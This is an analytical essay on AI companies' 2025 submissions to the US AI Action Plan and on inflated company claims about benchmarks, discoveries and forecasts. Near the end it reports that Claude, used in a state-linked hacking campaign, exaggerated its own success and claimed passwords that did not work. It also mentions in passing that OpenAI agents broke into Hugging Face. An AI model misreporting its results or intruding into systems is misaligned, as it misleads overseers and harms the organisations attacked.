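In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to include in a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta replied in March. Each company described AI and listed its requests in the same document, so readers can check whether the description supports the requests. These requests matter more to the companies' finances than the Pentagon awards do. They cover who may buy advanced chips, which state laws apply to AI developers, whether developers must pay for training data, and how quickly they can get electricity.

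Anthropic made the most specific forecast. Anthropic (2025) told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. The company was less careful in the introduction to the same filing, where it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and in a public post about the filing, where it said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By writing "will", Anthropic asked officials to do much more than plan for a possibility. As evidence for the date, it mentioned current research trends and cited an essay by Amodei, which is thin support for the stronger wording.

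OpenAI (2025) gave no date for AGI, but wrote that American AI "approaches" AGI while the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The year refers to China's ambition, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a deadline for AGI too. OpenAI also made three claims about progress: a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, the cost of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and computers now beat people on a new benchmark within a year or two instead of twenty. If the first claim is right, each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost, so the steps are worth buying only if their economic value grows at least as fast. OpenAI said it believes the value does grow that fast, but gave no evidence.

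OpenAI illustrated the falling costs with a 150-fold drop in the price per token, the unit of text that models process, between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But its list price for a million input tokens fell from $30 to $5 between those models, a sixfold drop. Prices were falling fast, but the example overstated the drop for GPT-4o by a factor of about 25. A drop of 100 to 200 times fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

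Google and Meta wanted many of the same policies but relied much less on AGI. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) calls AI's potential "nearly unlimited" but argues for investment and lighter rules without forecasting AGI. It also complains that policymakers have paid too much attention to AI's risks. Meta argued that open models are essential to beating China, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Platformer's writer, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, noticed that OpenAI and Meta were both using the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was well known. DeepSeek's success is therefore probably not their main reason for wanting those policies.

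### Export controls on chips

The companies disagreed most about chip exports. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy American AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China could not buy the best chips.

Anthropic wanted tighter controls and asked the government to restrict sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that existing limits did not cover. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips for initial training, but it is very good at generating text, and newer training methods require a model to generate a lot of it. Anthropic also wanted to lower the number of chips a middle-tier buyer could order without review, then 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. It repeated the case in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), its filing on the Diffusion Rule.

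Google, itself a cloud provider, objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and abolish the caps there. It called those countries a "Serviceable Addressable Market", a term from business plans. But OpenAI also suggested extending the controls on China to chips for large-scale text generation, which would probably have covered the H20. Mistral, a French developer of open models, warned that too many chip rules could push innovation abroad, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

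Anthropic's case for banning chip sales to China depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in two years, China has little time to replace the chips it cannot buy, and a ban could keep it behind when it matters most. If it takes fifteen years, the same ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and plenty of time to catch up. The request follows from Anthropic's forecast, so an official who doubts the forecast should be less sure about the ban. Anthropic's account of the past was shakier. Earlier controls may well have slowed China, but Anthropic wrote that they had kept rivals from achieving significant advances, while OpenAI told the same office that DeepSeek's R1 was at best on par with several American models.

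Nvidia loses the most from tighter controls, since it cannot replace all its Chinese customers. It accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. American AI companies gain if their Chinese competitors have less computing power, and may also find chips easier to buy. Anthropic took some commercial risk by asking for tighter controls, because it buys computing power from Google, which opposed the Diffusion Rule, and runs some of its models on Nvidia's chips.

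The government gave each side part of what it wanted. The Trump administration required licences for H20 sales in April 2025 and scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May. That summer it let H20 sales resume in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by that month members of both parties in Congress wanted stricter controls in the year-end defense bill.

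### Federal preemption of state laws

OpenAI proposed that companies share what they knew about risks and let federal experts test their models, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, the government would shield them from state safety rules for frontier models and make it easier for them to win federal contracts. OpenAI cited SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed, as an example of such a rule. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models, and Meta warned that differing state rules would raise costs. Anthropic did not ask for preemption in its filing.

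OpenAI argued that China benefits from state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true of almost any domestic regulation, and the argument doesn't show how much a particular law slows companies down. To show the size of the burden, OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced by early March. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that favours preemption, later found that states enacted only 131 of the 1,134 AI bills it counted in 2025. Many state AI bills also deal with matters such as deepfakes, which have little to do with training a frontier model.

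The trade group estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. More than 90 percent of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the group's assumption that state laws would slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

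Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to achieve part of the ban's aim with an order in December 2025, which told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that a president cannot cancel state law. OpenAI had conceded nearly the same point in a footnote to its filing, where it wrote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

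The pressure had some effect. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the trade group's objections.

The most serious bill in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group thought their June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, with a clause to stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan then proposed "floor preemption", under which any state law stronger than the federal one would survive.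 The same month, governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Floor preemption would give the companies little of the relief they asked for in 2025.

### Training on copyrighted work

AI developers train their models on vast amounts of text and images, much of it owned by others. They say American law already allows this as "fair use", the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI and Google asked the government to protect that position, and Meta asked Trump to declare it by executive order. Anthropic's filing did not mention copyright, but the company belongs to a coalition, AI Progress (2025), that asked the government to affirm that training is fair use. The coalition's other members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

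OpenAI made the most dramatic argument in any of the filings. It wrote that Chinese developers will train on everything, and that if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That conclusion does not follow, because companies that lose fair use can still buy licences, although training data would cost more and some of it would be hard to license at all. A few pages earlier, OpenAI had written that it could now improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer questions, which makes new training data somewhat less decisive. Google argued that fair use avoids long and unpredictable negotiations with rights holders, which is a good commercial reason to want the policy and does not depend on claims about the country's future.

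Every developer that trains on copyrighted work gains from fair use, and small developers may gain the most because they can least afford licences. Authors, publishers and film studios lose income. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licences as other industries do. Rights holders also appealed to national competition. News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents news publishers, described how the United States could "solidify its position as the leader in AI".

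The White House left copyright out of the final Action Plan, published in July 2025, and the courts took up the question. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training, though one said that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Anthropic still faced claims over its library of pirated books, and it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle them. The settlement did not license future training, so it is only a rough test of OpenAI's warning. Even so, Anthropic's revenue kept growing at record speed despite the payment. The companies have kept asking, and in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, again argued that American developers are at a disadvantage against Chinese ones in training data, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

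### Energy and data centers

Anthropic predicted that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It scaled this up to cover the leading developers, added the power needed to serve customers, and asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new capacity for AI by 2027. Google cited a much more modest forecast, growth of nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's request follows from its prediction, which anyone can check because it gives a number and a date.

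All the companies wanted faster permits and more power lines. OpenAI also asked for public money. It supported loans, tax credits, a sovereign wealth fund and government guarantees to buy computing power. Such guarantees would shift to taxpayers some of the risk companies take when they reserve computing power ahead of demand. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, after his finance chief caused an uproar by mentioning a federal "backstop".

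OpenAI warned that without quick action, money for data centers would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. It didn't explain why investors who couldn't build in the United States would choose China over, say, Canada. Anthropic argued more plausibly that American developers might move to authoritarian countries offering them cheap energy, where foreign powers could more easily steal or disrupt their models.

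This was the companies' most successful request. The Action Plan promised faster permits, and Trump signed an order to speed them up the day the plan came out. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the changes and noted that much of the plan matched the company's own advice, but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards. People who live near the sites or share the grid may lose out. OpenAI acknowledged in its filing that new power lines raise the question of which customers will pay higher bills. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, and many winning candidates had promised to act on data centers.

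| Request | Claim behind it | Who gains and who loses | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls on China (Anthropic, partly OpenAI) | Powerful AI could arrive by 2027, and China must not catch up | American AI companies gain; Nvidia loses | H20 restricted, then allowed again; Congress considering stricter rules |
| Fewer limits on chip exports to friendly countries (Google, OpenAI) | The United States must win foreign markets | Cloud companies and Nvidia gain | Diffusion Rule scrapped |
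| Preemption of state laws (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | State laws help China | Large developers gain; states lose authority | No federal statute; Colorado weakened its law |
| Fair use for training (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | China will train on everything | Developers gain; authors and publishers lose | No federal statute; early rulings mostly favour developers |
| Help with energy and data centers (all) | Frontier training will need gigawatts | Developers and builders gain; some electricity customers may lose | Faster federal permits |
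| No export limits on open models (Meta) | Open American models stop China from setting the standard | Meta and Nvidia gain; sellers of closed models may lose | Action Plan endorsed open models |

### How a race turns a policy choice into a question of survival

In three of these disputes, the companies made a similar argument about China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor who teaches in China, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that moving a month faster does more for national security than any government oversight could do by reducing risk.

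Copyright shows how the argument works. When lawmakers decide whether developers should pay authors, they normally weigh the cost to one industry against the income of another. But someone who claims that AI will decide which country dominates the world can argue that, because China will not pay authors, each dollar an American developer pays them gives China an advantage. If the choice is between royalties and national defeat, lawmakers have nothing left to weigh. The same argument can be used against a state audit or an environmental review. Like Sacks's case against state rules, it works only if AI is very powerful, and the more powerful a company says AI will be, the less competing interests seem to matter. A company can therefore gain from an inflated claim even if the official who hears it never buys anything.

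Abiri says the argument rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that the extra speed makes a country safer on balance. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation, though much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. Against the third, he says that deregulation spreads dangerous abilities to everyone, including America's enemies.

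Abiri's first point is good but not conclusive. OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same narrowing gap, since a small lead gives more reason to hurry. A lead of a few months is worth little if rivals simply copy each new advance, but with recursive self-improvement it might grow, and Abiri's historical comparisons would be less useful. He also overstates his case when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of AGI that people cannot control, which is a stronger claim than most of the companies make. Like some other critics of the industry, he accepts its warnings about bioweapons and AGI when they support his argument.

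The race argument is also flawed because it can justify almost any request. Anthropic used competition with China to ask for tighter export controls, Google used it to ask for fewer burdens on exporters, and Meta used it to argue that American companies should give models away to nearly everyone. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) says that American leadership will depend more on open models available across the economy than on any single frontier model. These requests fit each company's business much better than they fit any shared theory of how to beat China. Anthropic sells closed models, Google sells cloud computing abroad, and Meta was giving its models away.

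Officials also make the race argument on their own, and by September 2026 the government was making it more bluntly than some of the people developing AI. That month, when several AI researchers were asking for restraint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd.

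### Lobbying for rules that bind the companies themselves

Some of the companies have asked for rules that bind them, so freedom from regulation can't be all that the companies want. In a 2025 filing, Anthropic said that developers, including itself, should have to test their models if evidence shows critical risks to national security. After winning changes to SB 1047, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it endorsed SB 53, the weaker California law that followed. Sacks made his accusation of regulatory capture weeks after that endorsement. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it, although his company later sued Colorado over a different law.

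OpenAI has changed its position the most. It wanted federal oversight to be voluntary in March 2025, but in September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules. It had good reasons, since its models had become far more capable and its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. It also had a commercial reason, because Congress had refused to block state laws and a national law had become the best remaining way to avoid having to follow many different ones.

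OpenAI's lobbying in the states makes the call look less generous. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier safety, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. He said technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed a softened version in December 2025, but repeated that they wanted a federal law.

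A company's response to Trahan's floor, a national minimum that states can exceed, would show which motive is stronger. A company that mainly wants safer AI should welcome it, but one that mainly wants relief from state rules needs a national maximum. When a company asks for mandatory national rules, officials should ask whether it means a minimum or a maximum.

Most of the political spending has favoured fewer state rules. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in initial funding. It supports candidates who want light national rules instead of state ones, and it chose Bores as its first target. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is not strictly OpenAI's. Meta set up separate groups to support friendly candidates in the states and promised them tens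 of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. These were opening sums and do not show what each side spent by election day. Leading the Future started with at least five times what Anthropic gave, and about 50 times what the Pentagon is known to have committed to OpenAI's 2025 contract by spring 2026.

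### Do the rules hurt smaller rivals?

A large company may support a rule that binds it because the rule hurts its competitors more. If complying with a safety law cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $20 million. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, made a related argument in December 2026 when he said that inconsistent state rules weigh most on smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

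The main frontier safety laws largely avoid this problem. New York amended the RAISE Act to use the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At $2 an hour for each chip, reaching 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. Hardly any startup spends that much on one model. Schruers's point applies better to laws on matters like age verification, which can affect companies of any size.

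The thresholds do not protect every competitor. The same $10 million cost would take nearly 2 percent of revenue from a company that makes $600 million, so it would still burden a medium-sized challenger more than Anthropic. A fixed computing threshold also covers more companies as chips become cheaper, unless Congress raises it.

Other requests would favour large developers in ways that a revenue threshold cannot fix. OpenAI asked for a faster way for federal agencies to approve AI tools, and one of its suggested criteria was that the seller have its own model in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark. That would help OpenAI and its main rivals but exclude a small reseller such as Ask Sage. Anthropic, which does not publish its model weights (the files that contain a trained model), asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". Developers that do publish their weights, from startups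 to Meta, cannot choose which countries download them, so such a restriction could end their way of doing business, depending on which models it covered. Of all Anthropic's requests, this one best fits the accusation of regulatory capture. However, Anthropic may sincerely believe that the danger justifies the restriction, and in June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's own models.

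## Which company claims were inflated?

The two claims that most clearly went beyond the evidence behind them were Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 in April 2025 and an OpenAI executive's announcement in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. Both were about what a model could already do, so outsiders could check them within days. The best-known forecasts and warnings are harder to judge, because some only missed their predicted dates and others are still disputed.

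| Claim | Main audience | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick scores 1417 on a chatbot leaderboard (April 2025) | Developers | Inflated |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (October 2025) | The public | Inflated, then deleted |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, against 7.8% for its predecessor (September 2026) | Customers and press | Real score, inflated comparison |
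| Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months (March 2025) | Foreign-policy specialists | Missed forecast |
| OpenAI: we know how to build AGI (January 2025) | The public | Too vague to check |
| Anthropic: AI did 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign (November 2025) | The public and officials | Open dispute, one detail corrected |
| Anthropic: Claude helped discover an enzyme system (September 2026) | The public | Open dispute |
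| Anthropic and OpenAI: we cannot rule out that our models help novices make biological weapons (2025) | The public and officials | Not inflated as worded |

### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores much like chess ratings. When Meta released Llama 4, it announced in a post that "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the post.

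Developers could not download that version. Meta said in fine print that it had tuned the tested model for conversation, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer. When LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

Meta knew that the model it had tested was not the one it released, so the claim was inflated. Meta disclosed this in the fine print, which makes the claim less dishonest, but few people read the fine print of a product launch. A spokesperson answered that Meta experiments with all types of custom variants, which doesn't explain why it advertised the score of one it had not released. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the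 team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and openly criticized Meta's management, but his account fits what Meta had already disclosed.

Maverick's chat version was one of many that Meta tried. LMArena let companies test variants under false names and published a score only for the model they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March.

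This can raise scores even if all the variants are equally good. Different voters judge each model on different questions, so its score depends partly on luck, and a company that keeps the highest of many scores is partly selecting for luck. Suppose each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models will on average score about two standard errors, or 20 points, above its real level. On the usual rating scale, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53 percent of votes, but many models are so close together that 20 points can move a model up several places.

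Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting one of their own models twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in its summary of a simulation that testing ten variants gains about 100 points, but later gives about 50 points for twenty, and these can't both be right. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It also argued that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for. Both sides have an interest,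 since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

LMArena is probably right that luck adds little in the long run. But new votes can correct a lucky score only if the company releases the model that earned it, and Meta didn't. Companies can also tune a model to the tastes of the site's voters, and new votes won't correct for that. Singh and colleagues found that when 70 percent of a model's fine-tuning data came from the site, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied, fairly, that the test uses an AI judge instead of human voters, but the paper reports a very high correlation between the test's rankings and the site's. Willison argued that if companies can keep their bad scores secret, the public learns less about how good they are at building models. LMArena's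 first replies did not address this, but by September 2025 it had a written policy of listing only models that are generally available.

### Astra's 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all the games. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9 percent.

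ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the test, ran Astra on two harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores of 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on one called the Provider Adapter. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, so memory mattered far more than extra thinking.

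OpenAI has a good argument for using its own settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, reports that the official harness threw away a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the game once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ChatGPT uses the same settings, and outside developers can turn them on too, so the higher score may be a better guide to what customers will get. The official harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help.

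The problem is in the launch post's results table, where OpenAI set Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with two changed settings, but not that Sol had run without them. OpenAI knew from its own experiment that these settings could triple Sol's score, so it had good evidence that the comparison overstated Astra's progress. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. The comparison with Claude is also doubtful, because Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to The Next Web.

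OpenAI also called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But in OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on a broad index of intelligence (65.7 to 61.2) and on a hard academic exam (65.0 to 57.2 percent). Astra led on most of the other tests, so OpenAI could fairly have called it the strongest model at many tasks.

OpenAI changed some of the figures after publishing them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2 to 2 percent, then returned to 4.2. Fable 5.1's reported score on a set of research-level mathematics problems dropped from 87.8 to 78 percent, then rose to 83. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Two Stanford researchers suggested that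 companies rerun tests under different conditions until the results improve, while an engineer at the data company Snorkel AI found late changes unsurprising.

The changes are weak evidence of manipulation. Some helped competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test, and OpenAI soon reversed several that had helped Astra. ARC Prize's results probably explain another change. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, its result at maximum effort, while the published version gave 99.9 percent, its result two settings lower. OpenAI discloses that it reports the best score at any effort setting. This is a minor case of the selection that Singh and colleagues criticised, and it made almost no difference here.

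### Earlier disputes over test results

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which other models had managed less than 2 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the announcement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, it scored about 10 percent. OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model in its own test, so the original score may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to how the public version would perform.

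Critics also accused xAI of publishing misleading charts when it released Grok 3 in February 2025, according to an article carried by BusinessGhana. The charts showed what Grok scored when it answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer. They left out the score that a competing OpenAI model got by the same method. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, but even if that is true, it doesn't make xAI's comparison fair.

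Google's best-known case is a video from December 2023 in which its Gemini model seemed to hold a spoken conversation about objects as someone moved them around. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and shortened the delays before its responses. It disclosed the shortened delays under the video and described the prompts in a separate post, but anyone who only watched the video would have thought the model could do much more than Google had tested.

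### Credit for scientific discoveries

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician. In October 2025 Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Bloom had listed them as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

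OpenAI's evidence supported the claim that GPT-5 could search the literature, but Weil claimed it had produced original proofs. He may have misread his colleague's post, but a careless claim can still be inflated. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim before it was discredited, according to The Decoder. Weil deleted his post. OpenAI's models have since done new mathematics, but that doesn't make Weil's claim about GPT-5 true. OpenAI credits Astra with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best result was 240.

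In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof covers a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads*, a blog post hostile to both OpenAI and Anthropic, the prize rules allow that version, but the more famous one without a force remains open. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, as a personal project. Buckmaster says he mentioned the project to a mathematician at OpenAI, and that a few days later OpenAI told him its model had produced a proof by the same unusual approach. He asked whether the model had trained on their work. OpenAI denies the substance of his account. The dispute is mostly about credit, and Buckmaster could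 be right about that even if the proof is correct.

Anthropic also faces a dispute over credit. It said the same month that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, "helped" may still be accurate, but readers who thought Claude had started from nothing would have been badly misled. A record of what the scientists told Claude and what Claude added would probably settle the dispute.

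### Forecasts that missed or cannot be checked

In March 2025 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing nearly all of it in a year. When the first deadline passed that September, AI was writing far less than 90 percent of the world's code. His prediction required a huge jump even at Anthropic, which later disclosed that Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code (the code accepted into its products and systems) before February 2025.

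Amodei was right that AI's share of code would rise. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code, and the figure reported in November was above 90 percent. Even inside one of the companies most eager to use AI, the forecast came true at least eight months late. It looks overconfident, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what evidence Amodei had about unreleased models, so it is hard to prove he inflated it.

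Amodei's later defence of the prediction is easier to criticise. In October 2025 he said it was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies Anthropic worked with. That is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure of just over 80 percent seven months later. He may have been counting differently, for example by including code that people later discarded, or thinking of particular teams, but without such an explanation his claim went further than the evidence supports.

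Sam Altman's statements about AGI are harder to judge because he has rarely attached a date or a test to them. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two to four thousand days would run to between early 2030 and autumn 2035, so the forecast has not failed. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Two weeks later he told followers on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold. That August he called AGI "not a super useful term".

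These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't built. But OpenAI did not publish evidence for its confidence, and Altman did not say what would prove him wrong. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said that for him AGI had arrived, though he conceded that everyone defines it differently. ARC Prize, whose test gave Astra its most striking score, wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Brockman's claim is only an opinion unless he names a definition that Astra meets.

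In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who suggested that AGI is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A system could pass that test by trading well and still fall far short of Amodei's Nobel Prize standard.

Elon Musk deserves credit for making a clearer forecast than Altman did. Musk's was probably worse, but it was easier to learn from because it had a deadline, and everyone could see that he had missed it.

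### Spies and biological weapons

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and stolen data from several. It said AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people mainly approving or redirecting it. If so, a small group of hackers could attack far more targets than before.

Independent security researchers doubted parts of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had traced the attack to China. It also left out technical details, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that defenders normally share so others can check for the same intruder. Some researchers noted that the hackers had relied on ordinary, freely available tools and succeeded against only a few targets. The headline percentage is also less informative than it looks, because AI could have done 90 percent of the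 steps without supplying 90 percent of the skill if people chose the targets and made the few decisions that mattered.

Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, which made the attack sound hundreds of times faster than it was. Within about a day, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, and marked the correction. Anthropic also disclosed in the original report that Claude often exaggerated its own success and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A company that only wanted to make its model look frightening would probably have left that out. The main claim remains open because the evidence needed to settle it is in Anthropic's private logs.

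Claims about biological weapons were better tested. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July for an agent in ChatGPT.

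Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial that summer with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one completion.

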